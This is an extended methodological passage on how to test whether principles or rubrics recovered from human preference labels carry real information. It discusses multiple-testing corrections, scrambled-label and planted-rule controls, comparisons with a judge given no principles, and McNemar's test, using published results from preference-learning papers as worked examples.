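The other remedy is to demand stronger evidence when there are many tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false success below 5%. With 100 candidates the threshold is 0.0005. The invented conciseness rule, which covers 80 pairs, would then need 56 right instead of 48. No principle could pass for a person with nine labelled pairs, because even a perfect record has a probability of 0.002 by chance. Passing would require at least 11 pairs, all of them right.

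Combining the two remedies is usually better. If we select five principles on the training pairs and use the test pairs to check which are real, the correction has to cover only five tests, and the threshold is 0.01. A principle that applies to all 65 test pairs would then need to match at least 43 labels.

Bonferroni is strict because it guards against any false success at all. Someone who wants a mostly reliable list of principles may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of worthless principles among those kept. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this. Sort the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, find the largest $k$ for which

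$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and keep the first $k$ principles. Here $q$ is the tolerated share, often 5%. Suppose five principles have probabilities of 0.004, 0.019, 0.029, 0.035 and 0.30. Bonferroni keeps only the first. Benjamini–Hochberg compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and keeps four. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction. It can fail for a list that contains both a rule and its opposite.

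A held-out score can still mislead about where a constitution's accuracy came from. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) optimised a written guideline that tells a judge how to set criteria for each pair of responses. In each round, a language model proposed 32 edited versions, and the search kept the four that led the judge to match the most labels in a set of about 2,000 human preferences. This selection inflates accuracy on those 2,000 pairs, but the final scores come from four benchmarks that share no pairs with them. On RewardBench v2, one of the four, the starting guideline already scored 85.4%, and the refined version reached 90.7% with the rest of the prompt identical.

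The improvement is real, but it is less clear that the human labels produced it. A language model that repeatedly rewrites a guideline might improve it even if the feedback were noise, because the model has already learned a lot about what makes a response good. Rerunning the search with random labels in place of the human ones would test this.

### The scrambled-label control

The control applies that idea to the whole recovery procedure.

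1. Set the test pairs aside. Recover a constitution from the real training labels and record its accuracy on the test pairs, $T_0$.
2. Toss a coin for each training pair and mark one response or the other as preferred. Leave the prompts and responses alone.
3. Rerun every step on these labels: proposing principles, clustering, sampling, voting and filtering.
4. Score the new constitution on the test pairs, with their real labels and the same judge. Call the result $T_b$.
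5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are $B$ scrambled runs.
6. Compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_0\}}{B+1}.$$

In about half of the scrambled runs, the discoverer would be given a label showing that the rater with the basil plant preferred the response with nine numbered steps and a paragraph of encouragement. It would easily generate a principle to fit that label, since "select the response that gives step-by-step guidance" is as plausible as "select the more concise response". The control measures how well such plausible principles perform when the labels contain no information.

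If the real training labels were no more informative than scrambled ones, the real run would amount to one more scrambled run, and all $B+1$ runs would be equally likely to rank first. The formula adds 1 to the count to include the real run, so $p$ can never be zero. With 19 scrambled runs, the smallest possible value is 1/20, or 0.05, which requires the real run to beat all 19. With 39, the real run can lose to or tie with one of them and still reach 0.05.

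A table in *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates the formula. The paper tests whether models trained on recordings of brain activity can help diagnose dementia, and it refits the classifier 100 times on shuffled diagnoses. Three of the five results have $p$ = 0.0099, which is 1/101, so no shuffled run did as well as the real one. In a fourth, the classifier distinguished Alzheimer's disease from frontotemporal dementia with a score of 0.670, where 0.5 is chance. The shuffled runs averaged 0.517 but varied widely, and nine of them scored at least 0.670, so $p$ was 10/101, or 0.099.

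Scrambled runs of Inverse Constitutional AI should be affordable. Findeis and colleagues put the cost of their AlpacaEval experiment at about $2.20 per seed, so 19 scrambled runs would cost about $42 and 99 would cost about $218. They estimate that reproducing all their main experiments would cost about $52. If the headline result is an average over six seeds, each scrambled result must be too, and 19 of them would cost about $250.

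The scrambled runs must have every advantage the real run had. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares labelled parts of a language model's internal computation with matched random ones. The labelled score is the best of several variants, so the paper also takes the best of six random candidates. If it had used a single random run, part of the labels' advantage would have come from the extra attempts.

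A partial version of the control needs no new model calls. The model that casts the principle votes doesn't see the labels, so one can keep the candidates and their votes, assign the labels at random, and redo only the filtering, thousands of times. This shows how good the best of 100 candidates looks by luck. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) uses a similar shortcut to study which features explain language models' choices between pairs of items. The researchers put the items in a random order, settled every comparison by which item came first, and recorded how often each feature won, repeating this 25,000 times without querying a model. For principle recovery, the partial control doesn't test the discovery step, in which the discoverer writes its candidates after reading the labels.

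### What to scramble

Tossing a separate coin for each label assumes that the labels are independent. If a dataset holds each pair in both orders, one toss should decide the labels of both copies. The dementia tests have the same problem, because each participant contributes many short recording segments. For one of the two models, the researchers shuffled diagnoses between participants and gave all of a participant's segments the same new diagnosis.

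For preference data, the control would flip one coin per rater and reverse either all of that rater's labels or none. This would keep each rater's choices as consistent as before and remove only what the raters have in common. A method that had learned the tastes of three prolific raters might score better on the real labels than on labels flipped pair by pair, but no better than on labels flipped rater by rater.

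Scrambling labels can also change more than intended. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, uses a shuffled-label run to check whether the fitting procedure alone would produce the effect. But the shuffled data also linked many more distinct pairs of answer options than the real data did, a difference the paper reports it did not control for.

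Assigning preference labels by coin toss erases the raters' tendency to choose longer responses, along with every other pattern in their choices. A recovery that found only "select the longer response" would therefore easily beat its scrambled runs. That would be a valid result, since a preference for length is information about the raters, but it would not support the other principles in the same constitution. To test those, one could draw random labels in which the longer response wins as often as it does in the real data.

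*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) has both kinds of control. The paper trains models on another model's choices between words. Its ordinary shuffle randomly reassigns those choices to the prompts. A stricter version keeps the overall collection of chosen words the same, so that word frequency can't explain a difference, and makes exactly half of the choices differ from the originals. With 100 training pairs, randomizing each label by coin toss would leave about 40 to 60 of the real labels in place. Fixing the number at 50 reduces that noise, but it also rules out the real labelling as a possible draw, so the argument behind the formula for $p$ no longer holds exactly.

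### Why scrambled runs need not score 50%

The judge's verdicts are not random even when the constitution was recovered from scrambled labels, because vague or contradictory rules let the judge defer to its own preferences. With no constitution, GPT-4o matched 72.6% of the original AlpacaEval labels and 26.9% of the reversed ones. Constitutions recovered from scrambled labels could therefore easily reach 60% on the original labels, but would probably score below 50% on the reversed ones. A recovered constitution that scored 55% might be worthless on the original labels but informative on the reversed ones.

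The discoverer is also biased toward sensible explanations. When asked to explain a random label, it may still propose that the chosen response was clearer or more accurate, and some of these sensible rules will pass the filter by chance.

Studies have found that scores after shuffling differ from chance even without a language model as judge. *Style over Substance* (2026) tests whether knowing only which models wrote two descriptions of an emotion is enough to predict which one people prefer. The predictor scored 65.5 on real labels and 47.3 when refitted after the link between authorship and preference was broken. The paper calls the lower score an empirical floor "rather than theoretical chance".

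*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) ran 512 shuffles for each result. In three of four conditions the shuffled average was within 0.0014 of 0.5, and in the fourth it was 0.436. The paper's main measure subtracts the shuffled average from the real score, so the low average made that condition's result look better than the others. Ranking the real run among the scrambled ones, as the formula for $p$ does, avoids this problem.

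### The missing published result

No one seems to have published a scrambled-label run for a method that discovers written principles or rubrics. (A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses, often written for one prompt.) The control is routine in neighbouring fields. *PReMISE* (2026) audits rubrics derived from preferences on four datasets, but its audit covers structure, reliability, resistance to adversarial attack, and fit to preferences.

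The closest run in form may be in *ReplayLens* (2026), a study of how AI agents use the outcomes of past actions. The researchers permuted the training labels within each of 192 blocks, refitted their model, froze it, and then scored it on the unpermuted held-out labels. Training on the real labels had given a small gain of 0.025, while all five permuted refits gave a loss. This is reassuring, though the $p$-value cannot be below 1/6 with only five refits.

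For principles, the best available substitute is the reversed-label experiment. The constitutions that GPT-4o recovered from the original AlpacaEval labels matched 68.5% of the original test labels. Those it recovered from reversed labels matched 66.4% of the reversed test labels, and so only 33.6% of the original ones. The two figures for the original labels are about 35 points apart, whereas they would have been about the same if the training labels had made no difference.

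The labels clearly influence the recovered principles, and it would be surprising if scrambled runs on the reversed data did as well as the real one. But the principles may carry very little information from the labels, because a constitution mainly has to convey that the rater wants the worse response to match the reversed labels. Findeis and colleagues also inverted the unaided judge's verdicts, which matched 72.3% of the reversed labels, more than the constitutions did. On the original labels, the unaided judge already beats the recovered constitution, and nobody knows whether constitutions from scrambled runs would do worse than the recovered one.

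### Keeping a rubric because it reproduces its own label

Some methods check each rubric against the same label it came from. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show a language model a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, and have it write a rubric that explains the difference. A judge then reads the rubric and the same two responses without the label, and the rubric stays in the dataset only if the judge's verdict matches the label. The method can also start from a ranked list of several responses, in which case the rubric must get at least half of the possible pairs right, but here too the model saw the ranking before writing the rubric.

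Suppose someone reverses the label on the basil pair. The original label produced a rubric favouring a brief response without unnecessary elaboration, and the reversed label produces one favouring a thorough, encouraging response. A judge applying either rubric picks the response it was written to favour, so both rubrics pass the filter. The filter is useful for catching rubrics that fail to express the label they came from, but it doesn't test whether the label was right or whether the rubric gives the reason for it.

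The filter can also pass rubrics that have no effect on the judge. If a judge ignored every rubric and agreed with 70% of the labels on its own, the filter would keep 70% of the rubrics, and each one it kept would have a perfect record. It would also discard the pairs on which the raters' taste differed from the judge's, which are the most informative about the raters.

A direct test is to reverse the labels on a random half of the pairs, generate rubrics for all the pairs, and compare how many rubrics pass in each half. If 90% pass with real labels and 85% with reversed ones, passing means almost nothing. A second test would hold out some of the responses to each prompt. With five ranked responses, for example, the rubric could be generated from three and tested on the other two.

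Liu and colleagues train one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge with them, then test the pair on new data from public benchmarks. The pair averages 70.1%, compared with 57.7% when the untrained base model does both jobs. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to the contrast between responses and to the consistency filter. But the comparison changes the rubrics, the filtering and the judge's training all at once, and models can improve a lot from training on a task's format. Training the same two models on rubrics from scrambled labels would separate these explanations. The paper's instructions forbid criteria that mention particular names, facts or topics from the examples, which guards against one crude form of leakage.

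Jia and colleagues avoid the circularity by keeping preference labels out of this step. Their judge lists how two responses differ and writes criteria for the pair without being shown which one a person preferred.

### Planting principles and looking for them

If a method does no better on real labels than on scrambled ones, either the method is weak or the raters had no consistent preferences to find. Distinguishing the two requires a positive control that uses data with known principles.

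Findeis and colleagues built three such datasets, each from three rules with ten pairs per rule. The *orthogonal* rules are the ones about cats and lemon ice cream, plus one favouring green over blue, and models should have no preference on any of them. The *aligned* rules favour truthful, helpful and polite answers. The *unaligned* dataset is the aligned one with every label reversed. GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the responses and carried out the recovery, with six random seeds.

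To test what the selection steps contribute, the researchers removed testing and filtering and filled the constitution with a random draw from the clustered candidates. They ran this ablation on the planted data and on AlpacaEval with reversed labels, using GPT-4o as the model for AlpacaEval.

| Dataset | Judge with no constitution | Recovered constitution, mean (lowest to highest) | No testing or filtering |
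|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 37.8% | 86.7% (73.3–96.7) | 51.7% |
| Aligned | 100% | 92.2% (83.3–100) | 69.4% |
| Unaligned | 0% | 84.4% (73.3–100) | 31.1% |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% (53.8–72.3) | 40.8% |

The method clearly works on the orthogonal and unaligned data. On the aligned data, the constitution makes the judge slightly worse, but the judge had no room to improve.

On the two reversed datasets, the untested constitutions average below 50%, though the spread between seeds is 18 points on one dataset and 11 on the other. Findeis and colleagues describe this as failing to beat random choice, but the constitutions still score well above the judge alone. On the unaligned data, a random handful of candidates raised the judge's score from 0% to 31%, presumably because the discoverer had read the labels before writing the candidates. So these runs measure what testing and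 filtering add to candidates that already carry information about the labels, and they can't replace the scrambled-label control.

The researchers also tried giving the discoverer a single neutral prompt, showing it five pairs at a time, and leaving duplicates in. Scores moved by as much as 22 points, but no change in score reached twice its standard error over six seeds. Removing the filter changed scores by at least twice the standard error on every dataset except the aligned one.

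One weakness of the accuracy figures for the planted data is that the test pairs are the 30 training pairs. The researchers fine-tuned a small reward model on the same pairs, and it scored 100% on all three datasets, which they warn overstates how well it would do on new pairs. Even held-out pairs of the same kind would hardly have been new, because all ten pairs for a rule answer the same question, such as "What is the capital of the US?" One recovered principle selects the response with incorrect details about the US capital. The researchers also used the orthogonal data to choose the length of the constitution. One principle gave 52.2%, three gave 75.0%, five gave 86.7% and ten gave 90.0%, and they settled on five.

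A planted principle also lets us check whether the recovered text names the right rule. In the orthogonal results, the most accurate constitution has two principles in favour of blue, although the stated rule is to prefer green. Its accuracy was 96.7%, or 29 pairs out of 30, so the judge got at most one of the ten colour pairs wrong. Either the judge did the opposite of two of its five principles, or the labels really favoured blue. The second seems much more likely, because the median constitution also favours blue, and the prompts that generated the data list the preferred option first for pets and ice cream and list blue first for colours. If the labels did favour blue, the method recovered the rule in the data and exposed a mistake in its description that the accuracy figure alone would not have revealed.

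### A planted test with held-out pairs

*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* reports a more demanding version of this test. The researchers took five principles from the paper that introduced constitutional AI and 150 rejected responses from Anthropic's dataset of harmlessness preferences. GPT-4o rewrote each response to follow one of the principles, and the rewrite became the preferred response in the pair. The researchers recovered constitutions from 100 of these pairs and tested them on the other 50. They also ran the method on two datasets without planted principles, and gave the judge an unrelated constitution for comparison, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs.

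| Data | Test pairs | Original method | Best variant | Unrelated constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted principles | 50 | 92.00% | 94.00% | 62.50% |
| UltraFeedback, pairs with widely different ratings | 500 | 71.20% | 76.20% | 46.95% |
| Harmlessness preferences as collected | 500 | 60.65% | 60.75% | 56.60% |

The variants' advantage on the planted data is equivalent to one pair in 50, which is too small to show which method is better. The researchers suspect that rules about cats scored 62.5% because the judge tended to avoid the harmful originals regardless of its instructions, which would raise any constitution's score.

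A language model matched the recovered principles with the planted ones and rated their similarity from 1 to 10. The original method scored 5.0, while the planted principles scored only 5.8 when compared with themselves and the unrelated ones scored 2.2. If the unrelated set's score counts as 0% and the planted set's as 100%, the original method reaches 78% and the better variant reaches 89%.

The method that scored 92% on planted principles scored 60.65% on harmlessness preferences that people had expressed. That is four points more than an unrelated constitution scored, a difference that chance could plausibly produce with 500 pairs. Success on planted principles shows that the method can find rules like the planted ones, but human data differ from the planted data in both the kind of rules and their strength.

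Planted rules never conflict, and each one decides every pair assigned to it, whereas human raters weigh several considerations at once and disagree with one another. Raters may also want long answers to coding questions and short ones elsewhere, a conditional rule of the kind the researchers say their method can't extract. The responses in a planted pair also tend to differ in unplanned ways. In the harmlessness test, GPT-4o wrote every preferred response and an older model wrote every rejected one, so a principle that simply favoured more polished writing could have matched nearly all the labels.

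A better positive control would plant a rule in real response pairs and weaken it until the method no longer recovers it. Suppose a rule applies to every pair and the labels follow it 60% of the time. On 100 training pairs, the rule's right predictions will outnumber its wrong ones by 20 on average. If there are also 100 independent worthless candidates that apply to every pair, the highest margin among them will average about 25 by chance, and the fifth highest about 17. The true rule would then make it into a five-principle constitution only about six times in ten, and the other four principles would be worthless. With 1,000 training pairs, the true rule's margin would average 200, against about 80 for the best worthless candidate, and the method would almost never miss it.

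## Comparing against the same judge with no principles

A recovered principle can correctly describe the raters' preferences and still not help a judge that already follows it. If a constitution tells GPT-4o to prefer accurate answers, GPT-4o may score far above 50%, but it would have picked mostly the same responses without the constitution.

For a judge with preferences of its own, 50% is therefore the wrong comparison. The score to beat is the no-principles baseline, that of the same judge without a constitution, and a constitution's gain is the difference:

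$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}(J, c) - \text{Acc}(J, \varnothing).$$

Here $J$ is the judge, $c$ is the constitution, and $\varnothing$ means no constitution. The gain can be negative, as it is for GPT-4o on the original AlpacaEval labels.

### The AlpacaEval results

In the experiments of Findeis and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo each applied them. The table gives averages over six seeds. The last column shows the result of reversing all of the unaided judge's verdicts.

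| Labels | Judge | No constitution | Recovered constitution | Gain (points) | Unaided judge, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 65 test pairs | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | −4.1 | 28.0% |
| Original, 65 test pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% | +2.6 | 33.1% |
| Reversed, 65 test pairs | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% | +39.5 | 72.3% |
| Reversed, 65 test pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% | +3.6 | 66.7% |
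| Reversed, 324 test pairs | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% | +27.7 | 66.2% |
| Reversed, 324 test pairs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% | +8.4 | 54.2% |

The reversed scores for 324 pairs come from subtracting the unaided score from 100%. The others are published results.

Adding the principles produces no clear gain on the original labels. GPT-4o's agreement with the labels falls by the equivalent of fewer than three pairs in 65, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's rises by fewer than two. Findeis and colleagues expected little room for improvement here, and aimed only to match the unaided judge while producing rules that people can read and edit. They suggest that the rules help GPT-3.5-Turbo because it captures these raters' preferences less well on its own, and hurt GPT-4o because five short rules are less nuanced than what it already captures. That is plausible, but the differences are too small to need an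 explanation.

The six seeds also provide less evidence than they seem to. The paper describes a random split for each seed, yet the unaided GPT-4o got between 46 and 48 of the 65 original labels right on every seed. Across six fresh samples of 65 pairs, the highest and lowest counts would typically differ by about nine. The runs probably shared most or all of their test pairs, in which case we can learn little from the average about how the result would change on other pairs.

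A more informative baseline in the same experiment was adapted from PopAlign, a method in which the judge writes principles for each pair and then applies them, without seeing any human labels. Principles recovered from people's choices had no clear advantage over the ones the judge wrote itself. With GPT-4o, the PopAlign baseline matched 69.0% of the original labels, and the recovered constitutions matched 68.5%. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the baseline matched 67.2% and the constitutions 67.4%.

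GPT-4o's gain of almost 40 points on the reversed labels looks like strong evidence, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did far worse with the same constitutions. Its score of 39.5% was closer to its score without a constitution than to 50%, though Findeis and colleagues describe its performance as no better than random choice. In the larger run, it scored slightly above 50%.

### Reversing the judge's verdicts

If a judge is right 27% of the time on a two-way choice, flipping its verdicts makes them right 73% of the time, so the original verdicts are very informative about the labels. On the reversed labels, flipping GPT-4o's verdicts beats the constitutions by six points.

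A six-point difference is only about four pairs in the small test, and the constitutions varied a lot between seeds. The larger run is conclusive, at least for those data. Its constitutions scored between 59.9% and 63.0%. The unaided GPT-4o never scored above 34.6%, so reversing its verdicts would always have scored at least 65.4%, which is higher than the best constitution.

The same holds for the other models to which the researchers transferred one constitution. Claude 3 Opus scored 24.2% unaided and 58.9% with the constitution, but reversing its unaided answers would give 75.8%. The gap is smaller for Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 59.7% with the constitution and would score 63.1% with its unaided answers reversed.

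So one sentence, "these raters prefer whatever the judge would reject", predicts the labels better than five recovered principles do. (The reversal happened in software after the judge had answered. Telling the judge to pick the worse response might not work as well, given how badly GPT-3.5-Turbo followed rules it disagreed with.)

Findeis and colleagues object that reversing the judge's answers only works in special cases like this one, and that the unaided judge can't adapt to a dataset. This is true, but one could easily adapt it by scoring it on the training pairs and reversing its answers if it gets fewer than half right. With 65 training pairs and a judge that agrees with 27% of the labels, this procedure would almost never choose wrongly. It uses the labels only to decide whether to reverse the judge, so a method for recovering principles ought to beat it.

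Inverse Constitutional AI beats the reversed GPT-3.5-Turbo on the planted rules about cats, colours and ice cream, where the constitutions score 86.7% and the reversed judge scores 62.2%. These rules have nothing to do with overall quality, so neither following the judge nor reversing it works well. On the planted dataset that prefers false, useless and rude answers, reversal scores 100% and the constitutions 84.4%. The best evidence that the method can convey more than whether to follow or reverse the judge therefore comes from the rules about cats and lemon ice cream, which the researchers tested on the training pairs.

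Most real raters agree with the judge on some pairs and disagree on others. Findeis and colleagues tested two groups of such raters from PRISM. The first group, whose members were all born in the same region, ranks Mistral-7b unusually high. On 30 pairs in which they chose that model over another, GPT-4o matched 58.3% of their labels without a constitution and 77.2% with one recovered from those labels. The second group dislikes Llama-2-7b. On 80 pairs in which that model lost, the recovered constitution raised agreement from 57.1% to 61.5%.

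Reversal can't explain these gains, because the unaided judge was already right more than half the time. But the researchers scored the constitutions on the training pairs, and they had selected the pairs by which model won or lost. In the first group, any rule that picks out Mistral-7b's style will match every label. The constitutions for that group favour conciseness, which may reflect the participants' taste or may just be a good way to recognise Mistral-7b.

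### Changing only the principles

For the baseline to be fair, only the constitution should change, but the AlpacaEval experiments also changed the instructions. Without a constitution, GPT-4o got a prompt about ranking models for a leaderboard from a human perspective, while the prompt with a constitution included an instruction to choose at random where no rule applies.

That last instruction matters a lot on reversed labels. With an empty constitution, a judge that really did choose at random would score 50% on the reversed labels, 23 points above the baseline, even though the constitution contains no information about the raters. On the original labels, it would score almost 23 points below the baseline. Part of the 39.5-point gain may therefore come from telling the judge to stop using its own preferences.

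It is hard to tell how large a part this plays. With untested candidate principles, GPT-4o stayed below 50% on the reversed labels, so it evidently kept using its own preferences on many pairs rather than switching to random guessing. A clean comparison would keep the constitution prompt word for word and leave the list of principles empty.

A fair comparison also treats unreadable answers the same way in both conditions. Evaluation software usually requires a verdict in a fixed format, and a judge with no criteria to report on may not follow it. Counting these failures as wrong answers lowers the baseline and produces a spurious gain for the principles.

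### Seven sets of rubrics against no rubric

The largest published comparison is in *PReMISE*, whose rubrics are meant for reuse across prompts and so amount to constitutions. The paper compares Inverse Constitutional AI with three other methods that derive criteria from preference pairs (Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ), one that derives them from a task description (AgentEval), and two versions of its own method. The four datasets are HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness preferences), HelpSteer3, expert prompts from Chatbot Arena, and UltraFeedback.

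For each dataset, the researchers gave the methods 1,000 pairs and tested the results on up to 3,000 others. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-32B. The researchers ran each judge with two prompt templates, one asking for a single verdict and the other for a score on every criterion before the verdict, which made six settings. To reduce the effect of randomness in the judges' answers, they sampled five verdicts per pair and took the majority.

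In the main results, each method's accuracy, averaged over the six settings, is between about 65% and 69%. The judges' accuracy without a rubric appears only in an appendix, although *PReMISE* says a rubric should improve on it.

One of the six no-rubric scores is unusable. Under the template that asks for a score on every criterion, DeepSeek-V3 often refused to answer when there were no criteria. Its accuracy was 48.4% on HelpSteer3 and 44.3% on the Chatbot Arena data, against 69.3% and 56.9% under the simpler template. Averaging all six settings would give a no-rubric score of 67.1%, and every method except the first version of *PReMISE* would appear to beat it. Excluding the affected setting for all methods changes the comparison.

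| Source of the rubric | Mean accuracy, six settings | Mean accuracy, five usable settings | Gain over no rubric (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | not comparable | 68.7% | |
| Auto-Rubric | 68.7% | 68.7% | −0.1 |
| *PReMISE*, final selection | 68.6% | 68.5% | −0.3 |
| AgentEval | 68.2% | 68.2% | −0.5 |
| AutoRule | 68.2% | 68.1% | −0.6 |
| CritiQ | 68.1% | 67.9% | −0.8 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 67.5% | 67.8% | −0.9 |
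| *PReMISE*, first version | 65.0% | 65.1% | −3.6 |

On average, no rubric improves on the judge alone. Only six of the 35 comparisons (seven rubrics in five settings) show any gain, and the largest is 0.8 points. In the excluded setting, DeepSeek-V3 answered normally on two of the datasets, where the best rubrics gained 1.2 and 1.8 points, so excluding it doesn't hide a large effect.

This changes how to read the headline result of *PReMISE*, an improvement from 65.0% to 68.6%. The first version ranked criteria mostly by how often they told two responses apart. Length tells responses apart very well, but the longer response may win only half the time. The final version keeps a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher on it. The improvement is real, but it comes from removing criteria that had made the judges worse, and it roughly restores their performance without a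 rubric. *PReMISE* does report that on Qwen3-32B its final rubrics rank below using no rubric.

The first version lowered the judges' agreement with the labels by an average of 11 points on UltraFeedback, but by less than one point on HH-RLHF. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4 rather than from people, which is probably why unaided judges already match 81% to 84% of them. Language models are good at guessing each other's ratings, so a rubric that overrides those guesses can replace many correct ones with wrong ones.

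Averages can also hide gains on particular datasets. Auto-Rubric helped in all five settings on HH-RLHF, by 1.2 points on average, and in all five on the Chatbot Arena data, by 0.9. On the other two datasets, it hurt by about as much in all five settings. The unaided judges were weakest on the two datasets where it helped, at about 63% and 58%. This is consistent with written principles being most useful where a judge's own preferences match the raters' least, though four datasets are too few to establish it.

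### How a rubric makes a judge worse

Losses can be much larger. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, had language models write a separate rubric for each prompt and used it to judge pairs of responses. They tested this on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and on about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena in the PPE benchmark.

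| Method | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
| Rubric written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| Refined rubric, best variant | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

When the model wrote the rubric without seeing any responses, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 points on JudgeBench and 12 on PPE. Shen and colleagues attribute this to generic criteria that add noise or distract the judge. The scoring method may also contribute. With a rubric, the judge checks each criterion separately, and a response wins if the criteria it satisfies have a greater total weight. Two good responses to a hard question may well satisfy the same generic criteria and tie. If ties count as errors, accuracy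 can fall below 50% even if the rubric doesn't favour worse answers.

A rubric can lower a judge's accuracy even if every criterion in it is better than chance. Suppose five independent criteria each pick the preferred response 55% of the time. A majority vote over them is right 59% of the time, so a judge that scored 67% on its own would drop to 59% by following that vote. Accuracy above 50% shows that a principle is informative, but only a gain over the judge's accuracy without principles shows that it improves the judge.

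Shen and colleagues analyse what makes a set of criteria work. Let $\mu_k$ be criterion $k$'s edge over guessing, $w_k$ its weight, and $\Sigma$ the matrix that records how noisy the criteria are and how far their errors coincide. If every edge is positive and the noise is the same whichever response is better, then

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{2\,w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right).$$

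The bound shrinks when criteria have larger edges and grows when their errors are more correlated. It is useful for comparing rubrics, but it has no term for the judge's accuracy without a rubric, so we can't use it to decide whether to use a rubric at all.

The refinement method follows from the bound. A model proposes criteria after seeing eight sample responses, and splits any criterion that more than two of them satisfy, since it is too broad to separate good responses from bad ones. It then drops criteria that overlap or that favour a weak model's responses over a strong model's. The best variant also reduces the weight of criteria that tend to agree. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on PPE from 67.1% without a rubric to 73.7%.

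None of these steps uses a human preference label. The rubrics help GPT-4o predict what Chatbot Arena users prefer even though they contain nothing learned from those users' choices, presumably by making it examine the responses more carefully. A recovered constitution could help in the same way. A gain over the no-principles baseline therefore shows that the principles help the judge, but not that they contain information from the raters. Showing that also requires the scrambled-label control.

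### McNemar's test

Two accuracies from the same pairs call for a paired test. Suppose a judge gets 65% of 3,000 pairs right on its own and 67.5% right with a constitution. Its verdicts might break down like this:

| | Right with constitution | Wrong with constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Right without | 1,725 | 225 |
| Wrong without | 300 | 750 |

The 1,725 pairs that it gets right both times, and the 750 it gets wrong both times, reveal nothing about the constitution. Only the other 525 matter. If the constitution were useless, each of those changes would be as likely to help as to hurt, so we can treat them as coin flips. This is McNemar's test. With $b$ pairs newly right and $c$ newly wrong,

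$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}} = \frac{300-225}{\sqrt{525}} \approx 3.3.$$

A useless constitution would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about once in a thousand tries. If we ignored the pairing and treated the two percentages as coming from separate samples, $z$ would be only 2.0.

The gain alone doesn't determine $z$. If the constitution had corrected 900 verdicts and spoiled 825, the gain would still be 2.5 points, but $z$ would be 1.8. Anyone who reports a gain should therefore also report $b$ and $c$.

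When few verdicts change, the exact binomial test replaces the formula. No constitution could have passed this test for the two Chatbot Arena users in Findeis and colleagues' experiments, because GPT-4o alone already matched all but one or two of each user's labels. For the first user, it matched 10 of 12, and the user's own constitution raised this to an average of 11.2. At best, a constitution could have corrected two verdicts and spoiled none, but two changes would both be corrections a quarter of the time by chance. For the second user, GPT-4o matched 8 of 9, which left only one verdict to correct, and the constitution raised this to an average of 8.5.

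The test also shows how small a gain *PReMISE* could have detected. If a rubric changes 17.5% of verdicts, as in the example, 3,000 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 1.9 points at the one-sided 5% level. Detecting a gain of one point would take about 11,000 pairs. So the results are compatible with small benefits on single datasets, such as Auto-Rubric's 1.2 points on HH-RLHF. That gain appeared in all five settings, but they share the same test pairs, so a chance skew in those pairs would affect all five. The paper reports a separate interval for each accuracy but not how many verdicts changed in each direction.

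Some verdicts will change even if the prompt doesn't, because language models usually answer with some randomness. In a check on UltraFeedback, *PReMISE* found that about 60% of the pairs a judge had got wrong came out right on repeated sampling, with no change to the rubric. A researcher who edits a rubric and retries only the failures will therefore see a large improvement whatever the edit was. Running the judge twice without principles and comparing the two sets of verdicts shows roughly how much change to expect. When a few people supplied many of the pairs, a bootstrap over raters should replace McNemar's test, just as it should replace the binomial test.

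### Measuring the gain in bits

Two and a half percentage points are worth more at some accuracies than at others. Information theory provides a scale that takes this into account. Assume that the labels split evenly, and that the judge assigns the same probability $p$ to its chosen response on every pair. Assume also that it is calibrated, meaning that it is right in a share $p$ of cases. Its verdict then provides

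$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information about each label, where one bit would settle the matter. At 65% accuracy this is 0.066 bits, and at 67.5% it is 0.090. The constitution adds about 0.024 bits per pair. Going from 50% to 52.5% would add only 0.002 bits, and going from 80% to 82.5% would add 0.053.

Over 3,000 pairs, 0.024 bits per pair comes to about 73 bits. Findeis and colleagues describe a constitution as a compression of the preference data, and by that standard 73 bits is not much. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, so five short principles take about 300 bits to write down. They would save more bits than that only on a dataset of more than 12,000 pairs. The principles may still be useful to a reader, but they explain little of what's in the labels.

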